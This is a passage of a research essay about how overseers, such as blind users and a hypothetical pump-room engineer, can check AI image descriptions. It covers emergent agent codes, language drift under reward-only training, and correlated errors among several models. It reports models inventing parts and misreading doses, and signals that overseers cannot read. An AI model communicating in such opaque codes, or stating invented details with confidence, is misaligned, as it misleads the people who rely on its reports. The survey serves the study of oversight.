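| Sender's picture rotated | 92% | 56 |
| Each agent sees its own crop and colouring of the picture | 72% | 42 |
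| Noise and rotation, and the sender must also work out the rotation | 72% | 43 |
| Own crop and colouring, and the sender must also work out the rotation | 53% | 37 |

Noise and rotation on one side barely helped. Separate crops and colours, or an extra task, made the messages convey more about the kind of object, but the agents won fewer rounds. The best result, 37, is still slightly closer to the score of a pure hash than to that of a message that fully conveys the kind of object. Mihai and Hare say they can't tell what else the messages contained, which might have been attributes of the object or just a more robust hash.

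Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, showed that a large set of distractors is not enough to make agents communicate about objects. Their receiver also chose among 128 pictures, so guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time. Agents that saw identical pictures in training succeeded about 92% of the time on photographs, but also 43% or 85% of the time on noise, depending on whether they shared a visual network. When the agents saw the target with different crops, colours and blurring during training, success fell to about 82% on photographs and 0.8% on noise. Some of their symbols then had recognisable themes, such as birds on branches, dogs indoors and things that glow in the dark. Others were harder to describe, and Dessì and colleagues call the symbols only partly interpretable.

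The content of the signals can also change while the success rate stays about the same. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) trained agents on the pixels of pictures that each showed one coloured shape. With 19 distractors, the agents succeeded 94% of the time, and their messages gave the object's position, starting with the horizontal coordinate and ending with the vertical. With one distractor, they succeeded 93% of the time using 13 messages that matched no obvious property. When the object appeared in different places for the two agents, they used eight messages, mostly for colour, and succeeded 86% of the time. When the researchers also balanced the colours and shapes, the agents used five messages that sorted the objects perfectly by colour and ignored shape, and they succeeded 90% of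 the time. Someone who applied the code from the first game to the last would have read colours as positions, and could not have detected the mistake from the agents' success rate.

The pump's year without a fault therefore shows that the second model responds suitably to the first model's messages, but not that the engineer reads them correctly, because the pump's operation doesn't depend on the engineer's reading. Two models could coordinate perfectly using a signal that the engineer takes to mean "left valve closed" but that tracks the brightness of an indicator lamp.

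### Agents that already know a language

The agents in these older experiments were small networks that started with no language, and no one would use them to report on a pump room. Recent experiments use models that have already learned from human text.

In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) gave people and the language model Llama 3 70B the same made-up words, such as "watopo", for sets of coloured shapes. Pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs then used the words in a referential game and could change them as they played. All three kinds learned to communicate reliably. The models' languages varied less than the human ones and used one word for several meanings more often, but the mixed pairs' languages ended up closer to the human ones. The model received each item as a written list of its shape, colour and number, so the experiment could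 not test whether words depend on a picture.

*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) tested four vision-language models by asking them to describe one of ten pictures for a receiver, with no training on the task. When limited to one word, OpenAI's GPT-4o invented words such as "Surfdog" for a photograph. When told to create an efficient language for pictures of flags, it reached 89% accuracy with about ten characters per description, compared with 79% for ordinary language of that length. A receiver that wasn't told about the invented language did 10 to 15 points worse on flags and 30 to 40 points worse on pictures of simple 3D objects. With suitable instructions, models could also produce descriptions that outsiders found hard to interpret.

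Fifteen people also took the receiver's place. They picked the right flag 85% of the time from GPT-4o's ordinary descriptions and 43% of the time from its efficient ones, while another copy of GPT-4o scored 97% and 71%. Part of the drop comes from length, since the ordinary descriptions had up to five words and the efficient ones had only one, but the copy of GPT-4o still picked the right flag from a single word more often than people did.

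### Whether human meanings survive training

A modern model may be less prone to this problem than the early agents, because it learned words like "valve" from people, while the early agents had no reason to divide the world up as people do. The 85% score supports this, since people could use GPT-4o's ordinary descriptions without learning anything new. But Carmeli and colleagues only prompted their models, whereas the early agents' signals came from training that rewarded success alone. Similar training can change a model that already knows a language.

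Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied language models that write out their reasoning and get a reward only if the final answer is correct. If $x$ is the question, $z$ the reasoning and $y$ the correct answer, the expected reward depends on

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(y \mid x, z)\,\pi(z \mid x)$$

where $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities. The reasoning has the same role here as the symbol in the referential game, because any wording that leads to the right answer earns the full reward. Sullivan and Koller measure drift as the divergence between how people would write and how the model writes:

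$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P^{\mathrm{HL}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

Here $P^{\mathrm{HL}}$ is the distribution of human language. They prove that training a model to imitate a fixed set of texts puts an upper limit on this quantity, while training on correct answers alone does not.

The proof shows that drift is possible, but it does not show that words will change their referents. The measure of drift grows without limit if a model almost never produces one sentence that people write, even if the model writes ordinary English. Sullivan and Koller give an example of a shifted referent, in which a small trained model confuses the price of grooming a dog with the price of the dog, but this could also be an ordinary mistake. They report that drift appears mainly when a task requires something the original model could not do. They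 studied only text models, so it is still unknown whether "left valve" would drift in a vision-language model trained this way.

Older networks provide more direct evidence. Sullivan and Koller cite work from 2020 by Lazaridou and others, who trained language models to play referential games and saw the meanings of words shift. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) describes another finding from that period that drift can occur when a speaker learns to exploit statistical quirks in its listener's behaviour. Later training can therefore erode the advantage of starting from human meanings.

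One response is to reward the speaker for how a person would understand its words, as well as for the outcome. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) starts from the finding that current vision-language models add unnecessary detail and often fail to single out the object they mean. A second model estimates where a human listener would look while taking in a description, and the speaker's reward depends on those estimates. The resulting descriptions picked out objects much better than those from training on outcomes alone. A speaker might still learn to exploit errors in the estimates. The method also needs a listener who can look at the picture, so the engineer could not use the same test on a model's report about the valve, though they could benefit from a model trained this way.

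## Blind people checking AI descriptions of their surroundings

Blind people who use description apps cannot see the pictures being described, and few people have more practice at deciding whether to believe what a model tells them. The app Be My Eyes has connected them with sighted volunteers through a phone camera since 2015. In 2023 it added Be My AI, which describes a photograph the user takes and then answers questions about the details, without the wait for a volunteer, as Robinson (2026) explains in an article for the University of Maryland. These users are overseers in the same sense as the engineer, but they have a large advantage because they are usually in the scene the model describes and can touch it.

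### How people check

*Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 26 people who used such apps daily or weekly, 25 of them blind and one with low vision. These users tested the apps on familiar things, where a mistake would do no harm. They also relied on their other senses and skills, compared results from different apps and devices, and asked sighted people when they thought it worthwhile. *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) describes similar habits among the 12 blind and low-vision people interviewed. Many preferred to find errors without sighted help, using context, any remaining vision, repeated attempts and other apps.

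A blind person who tries an app on a familiar object learns how reliable the app tends to be, but its next description may still be wrong. Touching an object tests only a single statement about that object. A second app can expose a mistake that only the first app makes, but neither can read a label that is turned away from the camera. A volunteer on the phone also sees only what the camera shows, while a friend in the same room can look at the object itself.

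A second photograph helps if the first was poor. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, tested four vision-language models on 1,859 pictures of household products taken by blind and low-vision people. The best model identified 98% of the products in clear pictures and only 75% in pictures that were blurred, rotated, badly framed or otherwise flawed. But blind photographers often can't tell whether a picture is clear, or whether the next one is any better.

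Asking a sighted person is the most informative check, but people don't always want to. Garg and colleagues also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people, and more than half said they use only AI when privacy matters most. They may therefore have no second opinion on a medical letter, even though a mistake could be serious. Sighted help also remains better for some tasks. Aira, which connects blind people with trained sighted agents, now offers AI descriptions as well. Its chief executive told Semafor (*How AI is making assistance for the visually impaired more accessible*, 2026) that it will keep its agents because some tasks, such as working out how many stairs are left in a staircase, are still too difficult for AI.

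Hong and Kacorri measured how well people catch errors by giving their 12 participants 15 products to identify at home with a phone app. Participants picked up each product, photographed it, heard a label or "Don't know", and then judged whether the label was right. On average, they caught only half of the errors. When they repeated the task, they decided faster but didn't catch a significantly larger share. They also became less certain, mainly because the app gave inconsistent labels to similar products.

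The products included cola and diet cola, two flavours of one brand of sparkling water, and two kinds of coffee. Garg and colleagues suggest that people may have missed errors because the products were similar in shape and size. Someone holding a can knows that the label "oregano" is wrong, but can't tell by touch whether the can contains apricot or mango. The engineer has the same problem with two similar valves.

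Both 2024 studies mainly concern older systems. Hong and Kacorri's app could recognise only the 15 products and could not answer questions, and Be My AI was still new when Alharbi and colleagues' study appeared. A current model can often read the flavour printed on the can, so it should make fewer of these mistakes, but blind people are no better able to catch the remaining ones by touch.

### A button that was not there

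Acting on what the model says is a harder test. In *Lost in Instructions*, Padma Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) studied how blind people use AI tools to assemble, operate and repair household products. They first interviewed 15 people, one of whom recalled an AI tool telling her to press a button that did not exist. She kept running her hands over the surface, convinced that she was missing something. She said that in such a situation "you start doubting yourself instead of the instructions."

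The researchers then watched seven other blind people attempt four tasks with their usual AI tools, mostly Be My AI, and the manufacturers' manuals. Participants had four times as long as sighted people needed. They could ask the experimenter for help, but a task counted as complete only if they did every step correctly without it.

| Task | Completed | Steps correct without help |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble part of a desk organiser | 0% | 11% |
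| Assemble a ring light | 14% | 48% |
| Set a lamp timer, then find a fault | 0% | 11% for setting, 0% for the fault |
| Set an alarm clock, then find a fault | 0% | 0% for both |

One participant, a former carpenter, completed one task, the ring light. Padma Reddy and colleagues give an overall completion rate of 2.4%, which is one success in 42 if setting each device and finding its fault count as separate tasks. The step figures are low partly because one error made every later step count as wrong. Some of the difficulty had nothing to do with whether the models were honest or could interpret images. The alarm clock's manual, for example, was a fold-out sheet with six columns in three languages.

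Padma Reddy and colleagues found that 64% of all the AI responses contained invented content stated with confidence. The tools described a lock between two parts of the organiser, an AM/PM slider on the alarm clock, and a click, none of which existed. They also described the timer's "time now" arrow as raised when it was flat.

Participants usually noticed and recovered when the response was about the wrong step, such as when someone asked how to attach panels A and D and got instructions for panel F. They could detect this error from the words alone because they knew what they had asked. When the response was about the right step but invented a part or misdescribed how a part worked, nothing in the wording revealed the error. Participants then searched for things that did not exist or needed the experimenter's help.

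The study was small and took place in June and July 2025, when Be My AI ran on GPT-4. Newer models may invent less. The 64% also comes from unusually hard tasks, in which a model had to combine a manual, photographs and an account of what the person had done so far, so it is not an error rate for descriptions in general.

### What a hand can find out

Many responses contained nothing that a person could check by touch. Even when participants explicitly asked for non-visual instructions, about 80% of responses relied on colours, labels or references to figures. The organiser's manual identifies parts by letter, but the letters aren't on the parts themselves, so a blind person can't feel them. When Be My AI kept using the letters, one participant wrote back, "What the heck is A and B?" In another response, Be My AI explained only that B was similar to A.

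"Part B" refers to a specific piece, which a sighted person can find by comparing the drawing with the pieces on the table. The blind user knows only that it is the piece labeled B in the manual. Touch can help only if the description connects the letter to something a hand can feel. ChatGPT did this once when it described part A as a rectangular panel with an oval cut-out for a handle. A blind user can check by touch whether any of the pieces fits that description.

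Even then, the feature has to distinguish the part from the others. The organiser had 15 pieces, three of which felt alike except for details such as small protrusions. "A rectangular mesh" fits several of them, so finding one doesn't show that it is the piece the model is describing. The tools also named things inconsistently. One called the same piece a rectangular mesh, then a shelf, then a black panel, and a user who can't see the piece has no easy way to know that all three names refer to it.

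When a participant asked for help, the experimenter described each part by how it felt, explained how to hold it, and gave a way to confirm each step, such as checking that a slot held only one mesh and that the mesh did not slope. With this help, participants needed nearly 80% fewer clarifications than with the AI tools. As in the puzzle study, though, these descriptions were always accurate, and a model's may not be. A user who can touch the parts would at least have a better chance of noticing a wrong description.

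People in the interviews also had trouble with "left" and "right", complaining that instructions switched between directions relative to the person and directions relative to the product. One man wanted instructions to begin with how to hold the device, with the logo towards him and the hinge away, because "then 'left' and 'right' finally mean something." The engineer and the model could prevent similar confusion by first agreeing on a viewpoint, such as "seen from the door", provided the model can tell where the door is.

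Blind people can also indicate a part by holding it in front of the camera. Participants in *Lost in Instructions* did this with questions such as "Is this the manual override switch?", much as the mechanic touches a valve and asks "this one?" The tools often replied with a general description, such as a person holding a timer, so the user didn't find out what the switch was despite having pointed at it correctly.

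If the model names something a hand can feel, finding it is fairly good evidence that the model was right about it. Not finding it is much weaker evidence that the model was wrong. Let $p$ be how likely the person thought it was, before searching, that the button existed, and let $m$ be the chance that the search would miss a button that was really there. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the button exists is

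$$P(\text{exists} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{pm}{pm + (1 - p)}$$

Suppose the woman in the interview was 90% sure of the instructions and thought she had an even chance of missing a small button. After one unsuccessful search, she should still be about 82% sure that the button exists, so it was reasonable to doubt her search and keep going. If her search were thorough enough to miss a real button only 5% of the time, a failed search would lower the probability to about 31%. On a flat touch panel, where she would miss every button, $m$ is 1 and searching doesn't change the probability.

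The formula also shows why a confident model makes errors harder to catch for someone who can't see. The higher $p$ is at the start, the more searching it takes to reject a false description. Repeating the search helps less than it seems to, because a person who overlooks a recessed button once will probably overlook it again. A failed search is more informative when the description narrows where to look. If the description puts the button on the top edge, to the right of the only dial, a few seconds of searching are enough to reject it. Be My AI once placed the alarm clock's switch on the back panel when it was on the top, and someone who feels no switch on the back at least knows that the location is wrong.

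Touch is less useful for checking whether a description depends on the scene. The AI tools had often read the manual, so they could describe part A's oval cut-out without recognising it in the photograph. The person would feel the cut-out and reasonably believe the description, just as the engineer might believe a report that the model had copied from the log. This is harmless while the product matches its manual, but it matters when the model has to describe something the manual can't contain, such as whether a panel is now in the right slot.

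### Accurate descriptions and worse answers

Most uses of description apps are less demanding than assembling furniture. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, had 20 blind and low-vision people use a description app in their daily lives for two weeks. The researchers built the app to resemble Microsoft's Seeing AI and ran it on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They collected 551 entries between October and December 2024, each with a photograph, a one-sentence description and any conversation that followed.

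The opening descriptions were mostly accurate, and 92% contained nothing false. Researchers scored each description 3 if it contained nothing false, 2 if it had one false detail and 1 if it had more than one, and the average was 2.91. Participants asked follow-up questions in 68% of entries, and the app did much worse on these. Of 549 questions that could be answered from the photograph, it answered 57% correctly. Another 22% got an answer that contained something false, and most of the rest got an incomplete answer or none. Among the questions the app tried to answer, about one answer in four contained something false.

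Participants nevertheless rated their satisfaction at 4.13 out of 5 and their trust at 3.76. They typically gave low trust ratings when they discovered an error immediately. One participant asked whether there was blue mould on a piece of cheese, and the app said none was visible, but a friend nearby could see it. The app gave another participant the wrong position for a button on a car stereo. Both participants could check the app's answer, one by asking the friend and the other by using the stereo itself.

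Many other errors gave no such sign. Questions about text were the most common, and 35% of the answers to them were wholly or partly false. Mistakes included giving a medicine's dose as 200 mg instead of 100 mg, and giving the wrong cooking time. Both doses sound plausible, and a blind person can't tell which is right by touching the bottle. The trust ratings therefore partly measure how many errors people noticed. They also apply to whole entries rather than single answers, so we can't compare them directly with the error rate.

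One participant gradually stopped checking the app's answers because it had so often been right. But how many errors people find depends on which outputs they check. They would find errors in about five of 20 attempted answers, but in only one or two of 20 opening descriptions. A user who learns to trust the app from its descriptions of rooms may also trust its reading of a prescription. Similarly, if the model always describes the pump room well, the engineer could come to trust its answer about the position of one lever.

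The participants were all experienced users, and the researchers had told them not to make critical decisions based only on the app. Beginners without that warning might check less.

Blind people can also check a description by asking the AI questions. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the University of Maryland study that Robinson describes, analysed 418 interactions between 11 blind people and Be My AI. The median conversation had three turns and the longest had 21. Robinson reports that one woman asked about her bread dough's size, surface, air bubbles and flour one at a time, and called this "the only way to make sure that it was 100% correct."

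Her method gives her answers about the dough's surface that she can check by pressing it. If the model only said that the dough looked ready, she would have much less to compare with what she feels. But all the answers come from the same model, so they can agree and still be wrong. If the model has mistaken a floury worktop for part of the dough, more questions about the photograph may only produce more details about the worktop.

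Another participant photographed sausages about four times as they cooked, asking whether they were brown. He complained that he had wanted advice, such as how many more minutes to wait. But the repeated photographs also gave him a way to check the app, because its answers should have changed as the sausages cooked. If it had called them slightly pink every time, he would have had a reason to doubt that its answers depended on what was in the pan. A change from pink to brown is weaker evidence that they did, because a model could guess that sausages brown over time.

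Participants in the Maryland study also used what they already knew by touch. One technique the researchers taught them was to describe the object they wanted, such as keys with a round green keychain that has raised letters. If the model then gives a location for the keys, the person can reach there and feel for the letters, without relying on the model to mention a feature they can check by touch. Participants still wanted better ways to verify answers in high-stakes situations, and directions relative to themselves instead of the edges of the photograph.

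There is less evidence on how often errors do harm. The American Foundation for the Blind's *Innovation for Access* (2026) examines AI descriptions, captions and speech aids using a 2025 survey of 1,735 US adults, of whom 1,070 had disabilities. According to an article in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, *দৃষ্টি ও শ্রবণপ্রতিবন্ধী মানুষের সহায়ক এআই*, the report covers 622 users of image descriptions, about three quarters of them disabled, and 90 users said that AI errors had harmed them. Blind users suffered more harm than others. If the 90 are all among the 622, that is about one in seven. People can report only the harm that they noticed and traced to a wrong description, so the survey would miss someone who took the wrong dose and felt no effect.

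### Scenes beyond reach

Prothom Alo's article opens with a blind man whose phone describes a relative's photograph as showing a red rickshaw with a smiling child beside it. He cannot touch the rickshaw, photograph it from the other side, or find out on his own whether the child was smiling, but he can ask the relative, who was probably there. He would have no such person to ask about a stranger's photograph on social media. Hong and Kacorri cite earlier research in which blind people trusted automatic captions for such images too much, even when the captions made no sense.

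Most of the checks that blind people use depend on being near the object, and the engineer loses them too.

| Check | A can in the kitchen | A relative's photograph | The pump room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch or smell | Yes | No | Only through the mechanic |
| Another photograph | Yes | Only if the relative took more | Usually only from the same camera |
| Another app or model | Yes | Yes, with the same file | Yes, with the same feed |
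| Context | Where the can was | What the user knows of the relative | The drawing and the log |
| A person who can see | Anyone nearby | The relative, or anyone with the file | The mechanic, or anyone with the feed |
| Acting on the object | Open it | No | By remote control or through the mechanic |

Eight people in the diary study used the app to describe their computer screens when their screen readers failed. They couldn't feel a button on the screen, but they could check a description indirectly by pressing a key and listening for a response.

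The checks that remain for a distant scene are weaker than the table suggests. A frozen feed would mislead a second model, or a colleague who opens it, just as it misled the first model. Checking against context is even less reliable. A blind person who finds a can on the soup shelf has learned something the app probably didn't know. The engineer's context is the drawing and the maintenance log, and a report copied from the log will always match it.

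Acting on the scene gives better evidence. If the engineer can close the supply valve remotely, a drop in the flow through the supply pipe shows that the valve was open, as long as the flow meter works and nothing else changed. A blind person who presses a button and hears the alarm clock respond gets the same kind of evidence without needing a description. But some actions are dangerous. Opening the pump casing would show whether the supply valve was closed, but it could injure someone if the valve was open.

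The mechanic can make most of the checks that the engineer no longer can. He can follow the supply pipe by hand from the tank to the valve and feel whether the lever lies along the pipe or across it. He should do this before he hears the model's report, because if he has just been told that the valve is closed, he may first doubt his own hands, as the woman looking for the button did.

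## Comparing several descriptions of the same image

The engineer can also send the same feed to several models and compare their reports, much as some blind people try a second app on a photograph. If two report that the supply valve is closed and a third reports that it is open, the engineer knows without seeing the valve that at least one is wrong. If all three report that it is closed, the value of their agreement depends on how likely they are to make the same mistake.

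### Nine descriptions of one picture

Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested whether comparing descriptions helps people who can't see an image spot unreliable claims about it. Fifteen blind or low-vision people each judged descriptions of nine images. They got a single description for three of the images, a list of nine descriptions for another three, and a merged account of nine descriptions for the rest. Each set of nine came from running GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro three times each with the same prompt. Participants had up to four minutes per image to point out claims that were probably wrong, couldn't be verified from the image, or were a matter of opinion.

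A fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, built the merged account from the descriptions:

1. It split each description into *atomic facts*, which are small claims that make sense on their own, such as "the shirt is red".
2. It grouped the facts about the same feature. "A red shirt" and "a crimson top" count as the same claim, while "the shirt is orange" joins the group as a rival.
3. It joined the rivals with "or" and noted how many runs of each model supported each one.
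4. It then wrote a short summary of what the models agreed on, where they disagreed, and what only some of them mentioned.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a coffee table's top is described as marble in all three GPT runs and two Gemini runs, glass in all three Claude runs, and wood in one Gemini run. GPT and Claude were each consistent across runs but contradicted each other. Someone who had run only GPT or only Claude three times would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

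The second step can go wrong when it is unclear what the descriptions refer to. If one model writes that the left valve is closed and another writes that the valve by the gauge is open, the merging model has to decide whether they mean the same valve. If it wrongly treats them as two valves, it hides a real disagreement.

The counts in this table are totals over 45 readings per column, since each of the 15 people read three images in each form.

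| | One description | List of nine | Merged account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Incorrect claims rightly flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims rightly flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| False alarms | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Opinions flagged | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Irrelevant comments | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Perceived reliability (out of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

People flagged nine times as many incorrect claims with the merged account as with one description, without flagging claims indiscriminately. Excluding opinions and irrelevant comments, 5 of 23 flags were false alarms with one description, 17 of 86 with the list, and 13 of 104 with the merged account.

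However, Chen and colleagues did not count all the errors in the descriptions, so we don't know what share people missed. Nine descriptions also contain more errors than a single description does, so some of the increase came from having more errors to find. For example, if only one of the nine runs misreads a number on a map, people reading the whole list can catch the mistake, but most people reading a single description would never see it.

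The researchers also chose images likely to make models disagree, such as a crowded map, badly framed photographs, and an outfit whose colours might or might not match. People would probably notice fewer differences between descriptions of clear images. Lower trust was sensible for the images in the study, but the study can't show whether people would still trust accurate descriptions of clear ones.

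With only one description, people flagged 13 of the 24 claims because the description lacked detail and 5 because it used hedging language. One participant thought the description of a bar chart was very reliable because it contained no hedging, although it was among the least accurate. With several descriptions, people relied almost entirely on inconsistencies between them, which prompted 97 of the 101 flags for the list and 112 of the 118 for the merged account. One participant flagged a correct claim about Romania because only some models had mentioned that country. More seriously, people can't detect a mistake this way if all nine descriptions contain it.

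### What agreement proves

Suppose the pump has a dial with four settings, and three models read it from the same photograph. Each model is wrong 9.75% of the time, and the three wrong settings are equally likely. If the models' errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is

$$0.9025^3 \approx 0.7351$$

For all three to agree on a wrong setting, they must all be wrong, and the second and third must each happen to pick the same wrong setting as the first:

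$$0.0975^3 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 \approx 0.000103$$

The share of unanimous readings that are false is therefore

$$\frac{0.000103}{0.7351 + 0.000103} \approx 0.00014$$

or about 0.014%. An engineer could reasonably act on such a reading.

Now suppose that 5% of photographs mislead all three models in the same way, perhaps because a reflection looks like the dial's pointer. On the other 95%, each model is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. Each model's overall error rate is the same as before, since $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0975$. The chance that all three are right is now

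$$0.95 \times 0.95^3 \approx 0.8145$$

and the chance that they agree on a wrong setting is

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.05^3 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 \approx 0.05001$$

The share of unanimous readings that are false becomes

$$\frac{0.05001}{0.8145 + 0.05001} \approx 0.058$$

or about 5.8%, roughly 400 times as high as with independent errors. Nothing in the three answers tells the engineer which case applies.

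Adding models to the second case doesn't help. A unanimous reading is false 5.6% of the time with two models, 5.8% with three and 8.1% with ten. All ten models still agree on the wrong reading of the misleading photographs, and each added model sometimes makes its own mistake and breaks up a correct agreement. A majority vote would avoid the second problem, but it would still be wrong on the 5% of photographs that every model misreads.

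### How often models make the same mistake

The 5% is invented, but the correlation it produces is realistic. If each model scores 1 for every photograph it gets wrong and 0 for every one it gets right, the correlation between any two models' scores is 0 in the first case and 0.49 in the second. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) reports a similar correlation for 17 vision-language models from eight families (groups of related models, such as Qwen2.5-VL). On about 20,000 questions about photographs, the correlation averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. On two other sets of questions, the correlation between families was 0.46 and 0.58.

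These correlations show that models fail on the same questions, but not that they give the same wrong answer. Some of the correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would mark every model that read the picture correctly as wrong.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer to text-based multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%. On another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Kim and colleagues didn't measure how often two models were wrong together, so the engineer needs both their figures and Bugaud's.

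In the dial example, two models that are both wrong pick the same setting 97% of the time, which is pessimistic. Suppose they are both wrong just as often but pick the same setting in only 60% of those cases. A reading they agree on is then false about 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.4% if their errors were independent. In some subjects, models that are wrong match much more often than 60% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

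Better models may share more of their mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models matched more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar pattern in newer models that had to pick the better of two written answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent errors would predict. Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges:

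$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three models, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 1.41, so the second and third together added the equivalent of less than half an independent judge. The formula measures the statistical information in the votes and does not predict how often a majority will be right.

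To estimate the 5% for the pump room, an engineer needs photographs whose correct readings are known. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, calls this quantity the *shared-error floor*, the chance that every model on a panel gives the same wrong answer. In Liu's tests on text questions, the floor was 0.4% for a set of mathematics problems, 3% for graduate-level science and 14.3% for a test of broad knowledge. A floor measured on one kind of question may therefore be far too low for another. The mechanic could read the dial on a few hundred occasions, and the engineer could count how often the models all agreed on a different reading.

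Models may share mistakes because they neglect the same parts of a picture. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each image that a question asked about and measured how much six models' answer probabilities changed. Images where blurring had little effect on one model tended to be those where it had little effect on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. Zhang shows six examples in which three models were almost unaffected by the blurring and gave the wrong answer with over 99% confidence, for instance by denying that a visible object was there or naming the wrong colour. Three such models might all report that a valve is closed because valves in similar pictures usually are.

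Models also find the same kinds of task hard. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, compared tasks such as counting, reading text and judging depth. For any two kinds of task, the average accuracy of other models correctly predicted which one a given model would do worse on in 94% of cases. Models' own predictions were correct in only 52%. An engineer could therefore use published results to learn which readings need extra checks, and would gain little by asking the models. Because these results cover kinds of task, they do not show which individual photographs will fool every model.

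### Making errors more independent

More runs of the same model are the easiest to get but the least useful, because they expose only the mistakes that vary from run to run. Liu compared two ways of selecting among 12 solutions that one model had written for each problem. On 30 competition problems, taking that model's most common answer was right 36.7% of the time, while following the consensus of several different models was right 56.7%. On the science questions, the gain was only 2.6 points and may have been due to chance.

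Changing the prompt may not help much either. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, judges with different styles of prompt shared their errors as much as judges with the same style. Rewording a question can change a model's answer: when Chen and colleagues asked whether some clothes "go well with each other" instead of whether they "match", Gemini's answer changed from no to a qualified yes. But a changed answer isn't necessarily more independent of other models' answers.

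Using models from different families helps modestly. Bugaud found that one model from each of the eight families did almost as well as all 17 models on the main set of questions, scoring 86.6% against 86.7%. Whether two models come from the same company is a poor guide to whether their errors are independent. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different companies shared their errors about as much as three Gemini models did.

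Mixing strong and weak models increased independence more. The average correlation between a leading model's errors and a small open-weight model's was only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were wrong much more often, so their opinions deserve less weight. A majority vote of all 11 models was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

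All of these changes keep the same photograph, so if a reflection hides the dial's pointer, every model has to guess from the same bad picture. A photograph from another angle may remove the reflection, which is why blind people sometimes retake a picture from a different position. If each photograph had a 5% chance of misleading the models, independently of the other, both would do so only 0.25% of the time. In practice the two photographs will share some problems, such as poor light or a worn label, so the real rate will be higher. A second angle also won't help a model that has the lever's meaning backwards.

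A different kind of sensor shares fewer causes of error with the camera. Reflections do not affect a flow meter, and its reading does not depend on how a model interprets a lever. The meter can still fail, or someone may have fitted it to the wrong pipe, but these faults have little to do with what makes a photograph misleading.

If all three models also receive the maintenance log, they may agree because of the log even when the feed is frozen. Withholding the log from at least two of them removes this common source. However, comparing reports can't reveal the confusion over "left", because all three models may mean the camera's left and none of them uses the drawing.

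### What disagreement is worth

A defender of comparison can reply that it is useful even if it doesn't make agreement trustworthy. In the dial example with shared errors, suppose the engineer relies on one model and checks it against the other two. In 1,000 photographs, the main model makes about 97 mistakes. All three models make the same mistake on about 50 of these, which the engineer will not notice. On the other 47 or so, at least one of the other models gives a different reading. The models disagree on about 135 photographs, so by checking those the engineer finds nearly half of the main model's errors. The engineer needs no answer key and no access to the inside of any model to do this.

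Some direct evidence for this comes from vision. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes a committee of vision-language models that checked other models' answers about images. Each member marked passages as false, and a majority vote decided the result. In a competition judged against human markings, the committee came first in three of the four languages. The ranking does not show how many false passages it missed.

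Comparing descriptions also helps people decide which details to check. One participant in Chen and colleagues' study said that if one model described a bottle as square and another as round, he could settle the question by holding it. The merged account makes such differences easier to find. Eleven of the 15 participants liked its short summary best, and 13 thought the full list was too much to process because a screen reader reads it from beginning to end.

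The method may become less useful as models improve, if their individual mistakes decline faster than their shared ones. If each dial-reading model's individual error rate fell from 5% to 1% while 5% of photographs still misled all of them, comparison would expose only about 16% of a model's errors instead of nearly half. The results from Kim and colleagues and from Hossain and colleagues suggest this pattern, but both studied text, and it is not clear that the same will hold for vision.

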